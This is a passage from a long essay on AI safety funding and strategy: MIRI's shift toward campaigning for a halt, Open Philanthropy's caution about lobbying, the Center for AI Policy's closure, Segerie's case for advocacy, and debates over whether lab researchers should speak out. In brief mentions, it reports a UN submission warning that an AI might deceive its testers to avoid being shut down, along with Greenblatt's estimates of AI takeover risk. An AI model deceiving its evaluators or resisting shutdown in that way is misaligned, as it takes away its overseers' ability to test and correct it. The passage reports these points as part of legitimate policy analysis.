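Byrnes answered that showing a plan to be very bad is not enough, because its supporters believed every other plan was even worse. If somebody is going to build superintelligence anyway, whoever does it will face nearly all the problems on Wei Dai's list. Byrnes expected even a large international project to do no better than MIRI would have done in 2010, and probably much worse. This is a good reply if a halt is impossible. MIRI believed something close to that when it made the plan, but it now campaigns for a halt while admitting that the campaign will probably fail. The old plan therefore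 looks weaker by MIRI's present standards, because a small chance of success did not justify leaving the political route untried.

Another commenter would have wanted the plan carried out if the team had a real solution, had checked it many times, and had found a fair way to decide how to use it. Wei Dai replied that repeated checking by a small, secretive team in a hurry gives little assurance. Whole research communities have examined published proofs that a cryptographic system is secure, and years later someone has found that a hidden assumption was false. Proving such a system secure is a much simpler problem than aligning a superintelligence. He thought it lucky that MIRI's ideas had fallen so far short, because if they had nearly worked, MIRI might well have destroyed the world.

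Wei Dai gave Yudkowsky credit for changing his mind at all, which he thought few people manage. But the changes had taken years, and he thought the new position was often seriously wrong too. Habryka was more forgiving, pointing out that Yudkowsky had always said other strategies might prove better and that he would switch if the direct approach failed, as he eventually did.

Yudkowsky and Soares now reject the idea that good people should win a race to superintelligence. In the online supplement to their book, *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead and make sure good guys have the lead?* answers that it does not matter who builds superintelligence, because nobody knows how to give it the preferences they want. This technical reason would disappear if somebody solved alignment, but Wei Dai's objections about trust and power would remain. He could not recall MIRI saying, while it was pursuing its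 old plans, that nobody should build AGI. He wrote that he would be more tempted to forgive the rest if it had.

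## What have funders changed, and how do they judge their earlier caution?

Most of the field's money came from a few funders. The largest, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), explained in 2016 why it preferred research to campaigns. Its spending has since changed more than its statements about its past. As of 2016, it had given around $7.5 million in total to work on AI risk. By 2025 it was giving more than $100 million a year to AI governance alone, according to Jason Green-Lowe, director of the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a Washington advocacy group. His *An Activist View of AI Governance* (2025), a series of seven posts, argues that AI safety funders still spend far too much on research and far too little on advocacy.

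Luke Muehlhauser, who had run MIRI in 2013, later led Open Philanthropy's work on AI governance. In 2021 he saw no consensus even on whether speeding up AI development would be good or bad. In 2023 he wrote that "much has changed" and listed policies he tentatively thought would improve the odds of a good outcome. He did not call his earlier uncertainty a mistake, and someone who believes that useful policies became clear in 2023 can still think it was right to wait until then.

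Open Philanthropy does not seem to have said publicly that it was too slow to fund advocacy. In 2016 it warned that its way of working could leave many decisions to "an intellectually insulated set of people who reinforce each others' views". Green-Lowe thinks this has now happened in AI safety, but in 2016 Open Philanthropy was describing a risk it had chosen to take.

Coefficient Giving's published grants still go mainly to charities. In the comments on *Stop donating to AI safety research*, a reader listed several grants of more than $1 million that it had made for AI policy in 2025. Some went to research groups, such as GovAI and the Center for a New American Security, and others paid for AI journalism and advocacy on global catastrophic risks. The post's author replied that all the recipients seemed to be 501(c)(3) charities, and that the post was mainly about 501(c)(4) organisations,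 which US law allows to do far more political work. When a former CAIP employee searched the public grant records in 2025, they found only one grant to such a group from Open Philanthropy, Coefficient Giving's former name. It was a large grant to Americans for Responsible Innovation, which lobbies in Washington on AI.

Tax law partly explains why only a small share of money goes to lobbying. Donors can deduct gifts to a 501(c)(3) charity from their taxable income, but not gifts to a 501(c)(4) lobbying group. For someone who pays 40 per cent tax, a $100 gift to a charity costs $60, while a $100 gift to a lobbying group costs the full $100. The lobbying group must therefore do about 1.7 times as much good with each dollar to be the better choice. Many foundations and corporate matching programmes cannot give to a 501(c)(4). The small share is therefore not, by itself, evidence that funders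 are timid.

### How the Center for AI Policy lost its funding

CAIP began in June 2023 with four volunteers, none of whom had worked in politics. It was a 501(c)(4) that tried to persuade Congress to pass strong AI safety laws. Its model bill would have required independent audits of the most advanced AI systems and allowed a new government office to block a system whose audit was inadequate. CAIP wanted the government to be able to impose a halt, which is close to MIRI's off-switch, but it did not ask for a halt.

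In under two years, CAIP held 406 meetings with congressional staff and endorsed about a dozen bills. Three congressional offices accepted its changes to their draft bills, but none of those bills passed. CAIP was the only organisation listed as endorsing a bill to help laboratories that sell synthetic DNA verify their customers' identities.

In 2024 several donors gave CAIP six-figure sums after a half-hour video call, and Green-Lowe spent about 80 hours finding each new employee but only about one hour raising that person's salary. CAIP reached its full size of ten people in January 2025. Then its income fell by more than half. Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), Macroscopic Ventures and MIRI all turned it down. By May CAIP had about $150,000 left, roughly one month's costs, and Green-Lowe appealed to the public for donations.

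The appeal did not raise enough. CAIP stopped most of its work in June 2025 and laid off most of its staff. It has kept a small reserve to review important federal bills in confidence and support a network of volunteers. To restart, it would need about $150,000 a month for at least six months, which comes to at least $900,000 or so.

Open Philanthropy's email rejecting CAIP, which Green-Lowe published, is the best evidence of how the funder judged lobbying groups in 2025. Open Philanthropy praised CAIP's policy ideas and wrote that several advocacy organisations were now doing great work, with too few donors to support them all. But it held 501(c)(4) groups to an "especially high bar" because of their tax treatment and "heightened sensitivities". It also doubted CAIP's "political aptitudes" and found its lobbying record better than expected but still not strong enough. So Open Philanthropy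 no longer opposed funding advocacy, but it was still more cautious about lobbying than about research and did not apologise for that.

The former employee who searched the grant records at first assumed that funders were broadly opposed to advocacy. After talking to people who knew the funders, the employee put more of the blame on CAIP's own mistakes, but still thought that funders set too high a bar for advocacy and were biased towards research. CAIP had hired too quickly, put people in unsuitable jobs and lacked technical expertise. Its staff disagreed about strategy, and two of the founding team left early. Nobody the employee spoke to thought that CAIP had done more harm than good, but other groups could still have been a better use of the money.

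Green-Lowe gave a different account in replies to readers. He thought a colleague had lost interest in CAIP, mostly for private reasons, and that funders had read far too much into this. He also said no funder had given him details such as whom CAIP had offended or which of its proposals were unrealistic. If one had, he said, he would probably have accepted the funder's judgement that the money was better spent elsewhere.

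One reader of his appeal argued that silence from funders should worry a donor, because funders usually know more than the public about an organisation and have strong reasons not to criticise it openly. If all the large funders have declined to support a group, the remaining donors should suspect that something is wrong with it, even if nobody says what. This is a sensible rule for a donor who knows little about Washington, but it works only if the funders judged independently. A fund adviser who turned CAIP down wrote that they were "mainly deferring to what DC people told me". If several funders relied on the same few people, their refusals are only slightly stronger evidence than a single refusal.

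### Three researchers for every advocate

The series begins with the appeal for CAIP, then makes an argument that holds even if CAIP deserved to close. Green-Lowe argues that good policy ideas do not spread by themselves, because busy legislators ignore them and companies lobby against them. Someone has to turn each idea into the text of a law and persuade people to vote for it. He lists eleven proposals by researchers that nobody had drafted in detail or taken to legislators.

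*An Activist View of AI Governance* estimates that US AI governance has three researchers for every advocate, though the former employee thought five to one was more realistic. The paper calls this ratio backwards because it sees the central problem as companies profiting from taking risks, which it says researchers already understand and only political power can change. The employee also guessed that about 2.5 per cent of AI safety funding, or $20 million of $800 million a year, goes to direct advocacy, but thought the true share could be anywhere from 1 to 15 per cent. Nobody outside the funders can check, because many grants are private.

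The ratio also depends on what counts as advocacy. Green-Lowe counts people at Washington think tanks as researchers if they mainly write papers about policy options. MIRI's governance team also writes papers, but partly to give politicians something they can use. And a ratio can't show where the next dollar would do the most good. If one good lobbyist needs the work of three researchers, then three to one is the right ratio. Green-Lowe's list of unused proposals is better evidence, because a shortage of ideas can't explain why they are unused.

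One commenter objected that technical solutions to alignment might be more promising than trying to outspend a rich industry in Washington. Green-Lowe answered that he did not object to technical research and was comparing advocacy only with governance research. The commenter then read the earlier posts and agreed with him.

### Can fear of backfire justify doing nothing?

Funders told the former CAIP employee's contacts, in effect, that bad research usually wastes only money, but bad advocacy can do lasting damage by offending politicians, making AI safety one party's cause, or provoking opponents who would otherwise have ignored the subject.

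Green-Lowe thought the first two dangers were manageable. He argued that anyone who can hold a polite conversation will avoid doing harm in a meeting, and that about four hours of training would teach most people to avoid partisan language. He also said advocates should insist on sponsors from both parties for any bill they support. As for provoking opponents, he pointed out that they were already there. In 2024 Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon together employed 299 federal lobbyists, and at least one would surely notice an AI safety bill during the months it takes to become law. Because opposition follows the first serious bill whenever that bill appears, advocates can seem to have caused it.

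This is a strong reply to anyone who hopes to pass a law before the companies notice, but a weaker one to someone who wants to wait until the public is more worried, because the same opponents might then lose. Green-Lowe partly agreed with the case for waiting. He was not especially optimistic that Congress would pass CAIP's bill at once, and mainly wanted a bill and a set of contacts ready for the next crisis. He thought the movement had wasted an opening in the spring of 2023 because it had neither.

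Green-Lowe also calculated that if a law had a 0.1 per cent chance of preventing a billion deaths, and each life were worth $1 million, the law would be worth $1 trillion. He put the industry's cost of complying with CAIP's proposals at about $1 billion a year. But people who fear backfire worry that a law could make a catastrophe more likely. If a badly designed law also had a 0.1 per cent chance of causing those deaths, the expected benefit would vanish, however little the law cost. To answer this concern, Green-Lowe has to rely on the details of the bill, such as its powers to update technical limits as AI changes. He did ask critics to name a specific harm.

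A reader did name a harm from recent advocacy. People worried about AI had taken technical proposals to the Biden administration, which put some of them into an executive order in October 2023. The reader thought this was enough to turn Republicans against ideas they had been neutral about. Green-Lowe thought Republicans were less hostile than that, but he agreed it had been careless to push for an order that only one party supported. He concluded that bipartisan advocacy is harmless, so fear of backfire cannot justify doing no advocacy at all.

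That conclusion is narrower than it sounds, because he had just conceded that some advocacy backfires. Funders still have to judge in advance which groups will be careful. Open Philanthropy was making such a judgement, fairly or not, when it doubted CAIP's political skill. The argument does rule out a policy of funding no advocates, but few large funders had such a policy by 2025. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which pays for work on existential risk, had supported several lobbying groups, including CAIP, but LTFF seems never to have funded a 501(c)(4).

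### Do grantmakers know enough about politics?

Green-Lowe suspected that funders preferred research because most of their staff had been researchers. He looked up the careers of AI safety grantmakers at Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic, LTFF and SFF. He counted someone with only a little political experience as 15 per cent of a political expert, and split borderline cases evenly between research and politics.

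| Background | Number | Counted as political experts | Counted as researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear political experience | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Borderline, including posts not yet filled | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| A little political experience | 10 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Mainly research | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Total | 31 | 5 | 19 |

This gives almost four researchers for every political expert. The ratio would fall to about two to one if all five borderline cases counted as political experts, and rise to nearly nine to one if they all counted as researchers.

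It is less clear that the backgrounds of funders' staff explain their funding choices. If three-quarters of the people in AI governance are researchers, funders who hire from the field will mostly hire researchers, even if they don't prefer research. Green-Lowe treats the staff's background as the cause of the field's shape, but it could just as well be a result. He reached his explanation by ruling out every good reason he could think of for funding so much research, which won't convince anyone who still accepts one of those reasons. His practical advice doesn't depend on this explanation, however. People who have never worked in politics will probably find it hard to judge lobbyists, and Open Philanthropy seems to have seen a need for political experience, since it hired a political expert in April 2025, shortly after rejecting CAIP.

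Green-Lowe's last complaint was that AI safety funders had no detailed written rules for scoring applications. He had spent five years running grant competitions for homelessness services, where such rules gave each application points for specific results, such as up to three points for enrolling clients in health insurance. At LTFF, each grantmaker scored an application from −5 to +5 without a common list of what should earn points. Without written rules, he argued, grantmakers cannot tell whether they are following their principles or their tastes, and applicants do not know what to aim for. He would still let grantmakers overrule the points if they explained why.

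One grantmaker objected that groups would chase the points. If funders rewarded meetings with Congress, advocates would hold hundreds of useless ones. Green-Lowe replied that funders could also score the quality of the meetings. That would help, but somebody would have to judge quality, which would bring back the personal judgement he wanted to limit. Outcomes are even harder to score. A fund manager at LTFF had once suggested comparing projects by "microdooms", each a one-in-a-million reduction in the chance of catastrophe, so that a project that lowered the risk by 0.01 percentage points would score 100. The manager later dropped the idea because the estimates were too hard to get right. Green-Lowe had sent a prospective donor a 15-page estimate of the microdooms CAIP had averted. The donor seemed to find it promising but gave only to animal charities.

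Green-Lowe sent drafts of his last two posts to all five funders a week before publishing them. Several corrected facts, and one warned that public complaints might make it harder to recruit the political experts he wanted. He wrote that none of them answered his main criticisms. A commenter who knew about LTFF's difficulties with hiring said that very few qualified people want to be full-time grantmakers, so funds rely on part-timers, who take as long to assess as full-time staff and leave sooner. That explains why there are few grantmakers, but not why so few come from politics or ordinary foundations.

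Another commenter suspected a financial motive. Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main donor, and Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president, both stand to gain if certain AI companies do well. The commenter thought people tend to want a business close to them to succeed, and did not accuse either man of greed. Someone else suggested, more mildly, that some leading figures trust the companies to behave responsibly and so think it is too early to lobby against them. Neither commenter had direct evidence, and Open Philanthropy's support for Americans for Responsible Innovation is hard to reconcile with a wish to shield the industry from regulation.

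### Who pays for MIRI's campaign

In late 2024, MIRI did not know how many of the donors who had funded its alignment research would also fund its new work in communications and policy. It thought the new work might be easier to fund because the case for it was simpler, or so much harder that MIRI would have to cut back its plans drastically. It expected to end the year with $16 million in reserves, enough for just over two years.

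MIRI's December 2025 fundraiser, its first in six years, missed its $6 million goal but brought in more than any previous MIRI fundraiser. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) puts the total at $3.4 million, including a $1.6 million match from SFF. Roughly 350 donors contributed, and more than two-thirds of their money arrived on or after Christmas Day. Overall, previous donors gave 62 per cent of the donors' money and 195 new donors gave the other 38 per cent, so a good number of MIRI's old supporters have evidently accepted the change of strategy.

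In January 2026 an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million to close the gap. Shortly afterwards Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million, about three times what the whole appeal had raised. These gifts roughly tripled MIRI's reserves and let it hire with more confidence.

Moskovitz's money earlier paid for MIRI's research through Open Philanthropy's grants, and it is now helping to pay for a campaign for a halt. MIRI did not give his reasons in its announcement, so the funding does not show that he regrets the earlier caution. He may support a halt, or he may only want somebody to make the case for one.

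Moskovitz's gift also doesn't show that Coefficient Giving has changed its policy. MIRI names Moskovitz, not the foundation, as the donor. MIRI is also a 501(c)(3), so a gift to it avoids the tax disadvantages that Open Philanthropy mentioned when it rejected CAIP. A large grant from the foundation to a lobbying group, with an explanation of why it had lowered its bar, would be much better evidence of a change.

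Some smaller donors do explain their decisions. *Where I Am Donating in 2024* (2024) admits that its author gave existential risk too little weight in the past, for emotional reasons. It argues for policy work over alignment research, because researchers may well not solve alignment before superintelligence arrives, and favours advocacy for regulation that would pause or slow AI development. The admitted error is neglecting the risk altogether, while the case for advocacy is a separate judgement about what will work now, much like the one MIRI made in its January 2024 update.

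### Giving to candidates

Some people worried about AI now help candidates for office. CAIP, whose 501(c)(4) status allowed this, endorsed two candidates for Congress who had promised to promote AI safety. One of them, the New Jersey Republican Tom Kean Jr., later wrote to the heads of AI companies asking about their voluntary security commitments, in language resembling CAIP's candidate questionnaire. Green-Lowe wanted every large AI safety lobbying group to have an arm that donates to campaigns, but in 2025 most had none. After CAIP closed, his former employee recommended giving to political action committees, which raise money for candidates, because these donations show Congress that voters support AI safety.

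According to Transformer, countless posts on LessWrong discuss the benefits of political giving. Someone can argue that political donations do good now without thinking it was wrong to stay out of elections before. In 2016 there was no AI safety bill for a candidate to support, so a donor could have held the same principles and had nobody to give to.

US law requires political campaigns to disclose their donors, whereas gifts to 501(c)(3) and 501(c)(4) organisations can remain private. On LessWrong, people have asked whether a public record of campaign donations could later disqualify them from policy jobs. Donors can instead give to a 501(c)(4), which may run advertisements for or against candidates as long as politics makes up no more than half of its activity. It may not pass the money on to a candidate.

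## What do researchers and policy workers say they got wrong?

Several researchers and policy workers have been more willing than the large funders to call the field's restraint a mistake, some of them before MIRI changed course. Three weeks after ChatGPT came out, Katja Grace (2022) complained in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that people who feared extinction from AI had dismissed or ignored the idea of slowing it down. In her caricature, which resembles MIRI's history, they spend fifteen years trying to design a perfectly good super-AI, give up, and then reject international coordination as too ambitious. She wanted people to judge political plans by the same standard of ambition as technical ones.

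Grace had collected the reasons people gave for not trying to slow AI down. Scott Alexander gave three reasons: a slowdown would mostly hold back the United States and the more careful companies, global cooperation looked extremely difficult, and campaigning would antagonise friends at AI companies whose goodwill was useful. Others told her that regulators would not understand the technology, or that safety research is most productive just before dangerous AI arrives, so there is little to gain from delay. She also suspected that some people had less respectable motives, such as hoping to live long enough to enjoy what AI might bring, not wanting to sound like Luddites, or finding the problem of building a mind too interesting to leave alone.

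She first answered that holding back a technology is ordinary. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Hardly anyone tries to clone humans, and as far as she knew, countries had never explicitly agreed not to. Coordination can also come from stigma, professional norms or limits on chip supply, without every government signing a treaty. She also criticised the habit of treating a delay as worthless unless it can last forever.

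These examples show that restraint has precedents. They do less to answer the worry about a race, because a country that forgoes cloning loses little if its neighbour goes ahead, whereas Yudkowsky had argued in 2008 that a single defector could be fatal. Grace did not claim that a slowdown would work, and said she had no strong view on whether anyone should attempt one. She saw the refusal to think about it as the mistake, and stressed that she knew only her own part of a large community. According to *The AGI awakeness valley of doom*, support for slowing AI has become far more common there since her essay.

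In October 2023, the London AI company Conjecture made a harsher accusation in an essay titled "Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy". It criticized people who privately think that progress towards AGI should stop but consider this infeasible, so they ask for something milder and keep their real view quiet so that officials will take them seriously. The essay called this lying, even though these people avoid saying anything false, because it predictably leaves listeners with false beliefs. It also called it bad strategy, since a community whose members all do this can't even agree to say that it wants a stop.

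The accusation applies only to people who want a stop, and Karnofsky, for one, did not want one in 2016. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* complains more broadly that AI safety work has traditionally "excluded the public by design", with researchers, executives and policymakers talking in private. That is too strong a description of MIRI, which cut its outreach in 2013 partly because it thought others would do it better.

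### More meetings, fewer papers

In the summer of 2026, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who runs the French AI safety think tank CeSIA, published the most detailed of these reassessments. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (Segerie, 2026) argues that the field already has more good ideas than governments and companies are willing to use, so an extra hour spent talking to policymakers does more good than an extra hour of research. Segerie warns readers that he has a stake in this conclusion, since his think tank does the work he wants more of.

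One of Segerie's examples is the screening of orders for synthetic DNA, a fairly cheap precaution against engineered diseases that people have recommended for years and that is still not mandatory. Another is the nonprofit SaferAI's rating of AI companies' risk management. Anthropic scored highest, at 35 per cent. A company that copied every good practice already in use at any of its competitors would have scored 59 per cent. That supports his claim that companies leave easy improvements undone, but such a company would still fall 41 points short of a full score, and the rating does not show how many of those points would require new research.

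To describe what political will consists of, he sorts policymakers into four levels.

| Level | What the policymaker thinks or does | Segerie's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Knows that serious people think there is a big problem | At least a third of those he has met in international forums have not got this far |
| 1 | Is convinced that AI poses an existential risk | About 40 members of the US Congress are at level 0 or 1 |
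| 2 | Actively pushes for safety | None given |
| 3 | Pushes for safety even at some cost, or alone | About three members of Congress |

The people he most wants to move up these levels are the hundred or so who set the direction of policy worldwide, and about a thousand around them, such as ministers' advisers, senior staff and leading journalists. He estimates that most of them have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk, an impression based on two years of meetings, mainly in Europe and at international institutions.

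A commenter called Mass_Driver proposed an eight-step scale, which Segerie accepted. It separates people who are worried in private from those who say so on the record. That would help in judging MIRI's progress, because the members of Congress who praised its book privately but would not endorse it had reached the private step at most.

Segerie blames the field for much of this ignorance. He writes that it gives researchers more status than advocates, and that its funders treat a second group with the same message as redundant, even though people rarely change their minds until they have heard something several times from different sources. He cites a study by Broockman and Kalla in which ten-minute doorstep conversations shifted voters' attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the exact middle of public opinion to roughly the 53rd percentile. He concludes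 that one half-hour meeting with a minister's chief of staff achieves almost nothing, and that advocates have to keep coming back. The small effect also suggests that changing each mind will take a lot of work.

He cites one small effort that worked, by Samuel Buteau, who was working alone on Canada for the campaign group ControlAI. Buteau persuaded members of parliament from several parties to sign a public statement and set off a series of hearings on superintelligence.

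### Checking the counts

Segerie cites CeSIA's search of the 1,534 written submissions that the United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI governance had received. CeSIA found "cyber" in 518 of them, "superintelligence" in 15, and "takeover" in one.

A search for exact words misses submissions that describe the danger differently. A commenter called cloud had an AI model read every submission and found that 108 of them, or 7 per cent, raised loss of control or something similar. In one of these, MIRI warned of systems that might act in ways their developers "cannot reliably predict, audit, or correct". That is clearly about losing control, but a search for "takeover" would not find it. The African Union wrote that an AI might deceive its testers to avoid being shut down.

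Segerie replied that loss of control is not the same as existential risk. He used an AI model to search the 64 submissions that his own tool had labelled as about AI pursuing its own goals, and found about nine that mentioned extinction, human disempowerment or an uncontrollable superintelligence. That is 0.6 per cent of the total, so his broader claim that under 1 per cent explicitly discuss existential risk holds for now. But he searched a narrower set than cloud's 108, and neither reported checking the AI's labels against a human reader's. He added the 7 per cent figure to his post.

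He reads the low number as a sign that organisations censor themselves. Some surely do, but others leave out extinction because they have never thought about it, or because they have and disagree, and a word count doesn't show which reason applies.

Segerie writes that 40 current members of Congress have publicly discussed AGI or loss of control, up from a handful in early 2023, and that the number doubles roughly every 5.5 months. At that rate, the number would have grown about 150-fold between early 2023 and the middle of 2026, so even five members would have become more than the whole of Congress. Growth from five to 40 takes only three doublings, or one about every 13 months, though the faster rate may describe a more recent period. The rise still looks real, and it is bipartisan. In a later comment, Segerie gave the total as 39, with 18 Republicans and 21 Democrats.

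Segerie acknowledges that public discussion is also a low bar. For the top level, he names Bernie Sanders, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal. Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill that would require developers of the most advanced systems to test them for loss of control before release.

Segerie's figure of 3.6 researchers for every advocate in the United States comes from Green-Lowe's estimate of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates. The three-to-one ratio that Green-Lowe complained about comes from the same work, so Segerie's figure adds no new evidence. Segerie would prefer one to one, or even three advocates for every researcher, but offers no calculation to support either ratio.

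The comparison he takes from Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels watchdog, is his best because it counts meetings and needs little interpretation. Of 97 meetings that senior European Commission officials held on AI in 2023, 84 were with industry (ten of them with Google), 12 with civil society and one with academics.

### What Segerie admits about his own think tank

Segerie writes that almost every think tank whose staff talk freely to him about existential risk obscures the subject in public, and that CeSIA has done it too. During a website redesign, someone persuaded the CeSIA team to remove the page on risks to look more institutional, which he now considers an error. He also regrets cutting the detailed explanation of the dangers from the Q&A for a campaign for "red lines", limits that no AI developer should cross.

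Segerie's longest example is a joint submission to an international consultation by about ten organisations, most of which had signed the call for red lines. The text referred repeatedly to "unacceptable risks" without naming any, even cyberattacks. Its drafters feared that an official who disagreed about a particular risk would dismiss the whole letter. Segerie hesitated for two weeks and pressed them to name the risks. CeSIA refused to sign and sent its own submission. He calls the others' choice a defensible bet about a specific audience, and still thinks it can make sense not to be fully blunt at a first meeting.

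A reader named Benjamin then found no mention of extinction or loss of control on CeSIA's website. Even the site's summary of what CeSIA had told the UN dialogue listed biological risks, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, manipulation and child safety, but not loss of control. Benjamin argued that a policymaker who had just heard Segerie's warning would look at the site and conclude that the danger could not be real. Segerie answered that 99 per cent of CeSIA's impact came from elsewhere, that the website mostly served to open doors, and that restoring the page was not a priority.

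That is nearly the same reasoning as in the joint letter. Segerie may be right that few people visit the site, but his reply shows how easily an organisation can regret this kind of caution in general and still find it sensible in each case.

Segerie is also more lenient about the past than his title suggests. In 2022 a LessWrong post urged people to leave technical research and work on buying time. Readers objected that these people would do outreach badly and that bad outreach backfires. Segerie thinks their objection was "probably reasonable on the evidence of the time". He mostly regrets more recent failings: vague wording, too few advocates, and being too slow to make use of a crisis.

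The crisis he has in mind followed Anthropic's Mythos, a model whose hacking abilities alarmed governments in 2026. Although he argues for more advocacy, he concedes that Mythos may have done more to raise political awareness of cyber risks than every civil society group combined. But the ministers' advisers he met were interested only in cyberattacks, and some asked whether it was all hype. He thinks a shocking event leads to good policy only if officials already understand what it is an example of.

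### How much would political will reduce the risk?

Segerie illustrates the stakes with estimates from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who describes several scenarios that differ in how hard people try to make AI safe. In "Plan D", which is roughly the present, perhaps ten people in each company are trying to put safety measures in place. In "Plan A", governments enforce a strong international agreement and AI development slows down. Greenblatt put the risk of an AI takeover at about 45 per cent under Plan D and 7 per cent under Plan A.

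Greenblatt later wrote in the comments that he now expected a significantly smaller reduction, and that much depends on how well governments carry out the plan. Segerie updated his post with the newer figures, 45 per cent under Plan D and 19 per cent under Plan A, a reduction of 26 percentage points, or 58 per cent. Greenblatt also defined the scenarios somewhat differently the second time, which may explain part of the change.

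All of these numbers are one researcher's judgement of the value of reaching Plan A, not of hiring another advocate. The difference matters for Segerie's conclusion. As an invented example, suppose a campaign raises the chance of Plan A by one percentage point, while a research project lowers the risk under Plan D from 45 to 44.7 per cent. The research reduces the overall risk by about 0.3 points. The campaign reduces it by 0.38 points on Greenblatt's first estimate, which is more than the research, but by only 0.26 points on his later estimate, which is less. Segerie has given good reasons to want Plan A, but nobody knows how much a campaign would raise its chances.

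Other leaders in the field seem to share his priorities. Segerie cites a survey of AI safety leaders from the February 2026 Summit on Existential Security, in which advocacy, policy and governance were the top priorities. He does not say how many people answered or how the organisers chose them, so it is hard to know whom they represent. The answers also concern present priorities rather than past ones.

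### Should researchers at AI companies speak out?

Some of the people who could speak with the most authority work for the companies building the technology. Three days after MIRI's book came out, Mateusz Bagiński and Samuel Buteau published *Safety researchers should take a public stance* (2025). It was addressed to researchers who had joined such companies to make them safer, even though they thought the AI race was unacceptably likely to end in disaster. Bagiński and Buteau asked them to say publicly that they would prefer a ban on AGI. They asked the rest of the community to praise those who did and to be deeply sceptical of the motives of those who joined and kept quiet.

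Bagiński and Buteau mainly argue that silence prevents coordination. Many people at competing companies might be willing to stop if the others stopped too, but none of them will count on that while everyone keeps their willingness secret. A researcher can therefore keep working, and even try to win the race, while saying openly that an agreement to end it would be better. They compare this with the Cold War, when the United States did not disarm on its own but made clear that it would cut its arsenal as part of a deal. They also fear that an employee who stays silent and makes one small compromise after another may end up believing whatever justifies staying.

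Buteau said he has told several friends at these companies that calling for binding rules on every company is more loyal to their employer than nagging it to accept a burden alone. They agreed with the logic but said their colleagues would react badly, and that they might even lose their jobs for speaking out.

Employees who replied in the comments disagreed. Leo Gao of OpenAI repeated that racing to build superintelligence before anyone knows how to keep it from killing people seemed really bad, and wished everyone could coordinate not to. Someone who works on making Anthropic's models more capable called the world's approach "incredibly reckless" and was about 70 per cent confident that a global moratorium of a few decades would be a substantial improvement. This person stayed because it seemed valuable for Anthropic in particular to have influence, and said voicing such views inside the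 company had few drawbacks.

An OpenAI employee thought AI had only a tiny chance of killing or disempowering humanity in the next few decades. They opposed a pause because it would deprive people of AI's benefits, and because chips would pile up during it and allow a sudden jump when it ended. But they would happily support a ban that covered only dangerous superintelligence. Someone with these beliefs isn't hiding anything by staying silent about a general ban.

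Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave the most detailed explanation for refusing to call publicly for a ban. He did not think a ban was politically achievable, or that alignment was so hard that every other plan was doomed. He thought a public call would either go unnoticed or annoy people whose cooperation he needed. He explained that large companies generally let employees speak to journalists or appear on podcasts only if they trust them not to cause embarrassing headlines, and that communications departments often insist on the right to edit a podcast. He admitted that someone who heard him on a podcast and assumed he was speaking freely might draw some wrong conclusions. He regretted this but thought having influence inside the company justified it.

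Nate Soares, who had already argued for candour in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, replied that this cost was larger than Nanda thought, because politicians look to the companies' own scientists to judge whether the danger is real. He had heard that several elected officials took those scientists' silence as a sign that it was not. He distinguished between saying that AI carries a lot of risk and saying "please shut everyone down including me". He thought a researcher whose company withdrew permission to speak over a casual remark of the second kind should probably leave.

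Nanda doubted that a few more voices would matter when Geoffrey Hinton was already saying similar things, and would have been shocked if more than 50 employees at the companies joined in. He also thought Soares read too much into rules about publicity, because the people who enforce them have little to do with the engineers and executives a safety researcher tries to influence. They came closest to agreeing about persuasion inside the companies. Soares thought even twelve respected employees of one company could change what their colleagues felt able to say. Nanda liked that aim but preferred internal memos to public statements.

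Someone who had worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind expressed the clearest regret in the discussion. They had once agreed with Nanda but now agreed with Soares. At OpenAI they had felt a "vague miasma of fear" about speaking publicly, though in hindsight there was often nothing specific to fear. They now thought that people who rely on quiet influence mostly go along with everyone else and may strengthen the taboo. As evidence, they said years of quiet influence in Washington had mattered little once ChatGPT changed the debate. Another commenter pointed out that ChatGPT was a demonstration of what AI could do, so the example is weak evidence about what a few brave people can achieve by speaking up.

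A year later, speaking out looked less dangerous, at least for senior people. When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, he accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly supported him while still working there, and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that racing ahead at all costs seemed absurd to anyone who understood the stakes. But Hubinger's figure is the first of Soares's two kinds of statement, and people this senior are harder to punish than a new employee.

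### The case for continuing research

One researcher in the same discussion had the opposite regret. They had signed FLI's March 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and now thought it had been a bit premature. They argued that a pause will probably be short, so it should come when people can make the most of it. Within a few years, researchers would have better evidence of misalignment, and AI systems might do much of the alignment research themselves. Calling for a pause too early could look like a false alarm and use up the political will needed later. Someone replied that saying an agreement would be better than the race is different from demanding a pause today. The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction, also from 2023, was still useful for showing politicians what experts believe.

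Readers of Segerie's post questioned his premise that the field already knows enough. One doubted that today's best practices were sufficient but still thought that many researchers below the top tier should move into advocacy if they were reasonably good at it. Another, Jonas, expected future systems to keep learning after release, so a test passed on release day might mean little a month later. Advocates who had persuaded governments to require such tests could then have locked in the wrong rules. Segerie agreed that continued learning would probably invalidate many of today's tests. But he argued that companies will not volunteer data that might be used to restrict them, so without legal requirements researchers may not find out when their methods stop working.

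A professional policy advocate who had worked in corporate lobbying agreed with most of the post but defended research on audiences, arguing that companies use enormous amounts of such data to decide when and how to lobby. People trying to reduce the risks from AI have little of this data, and the wrong message can set some audiences against them.

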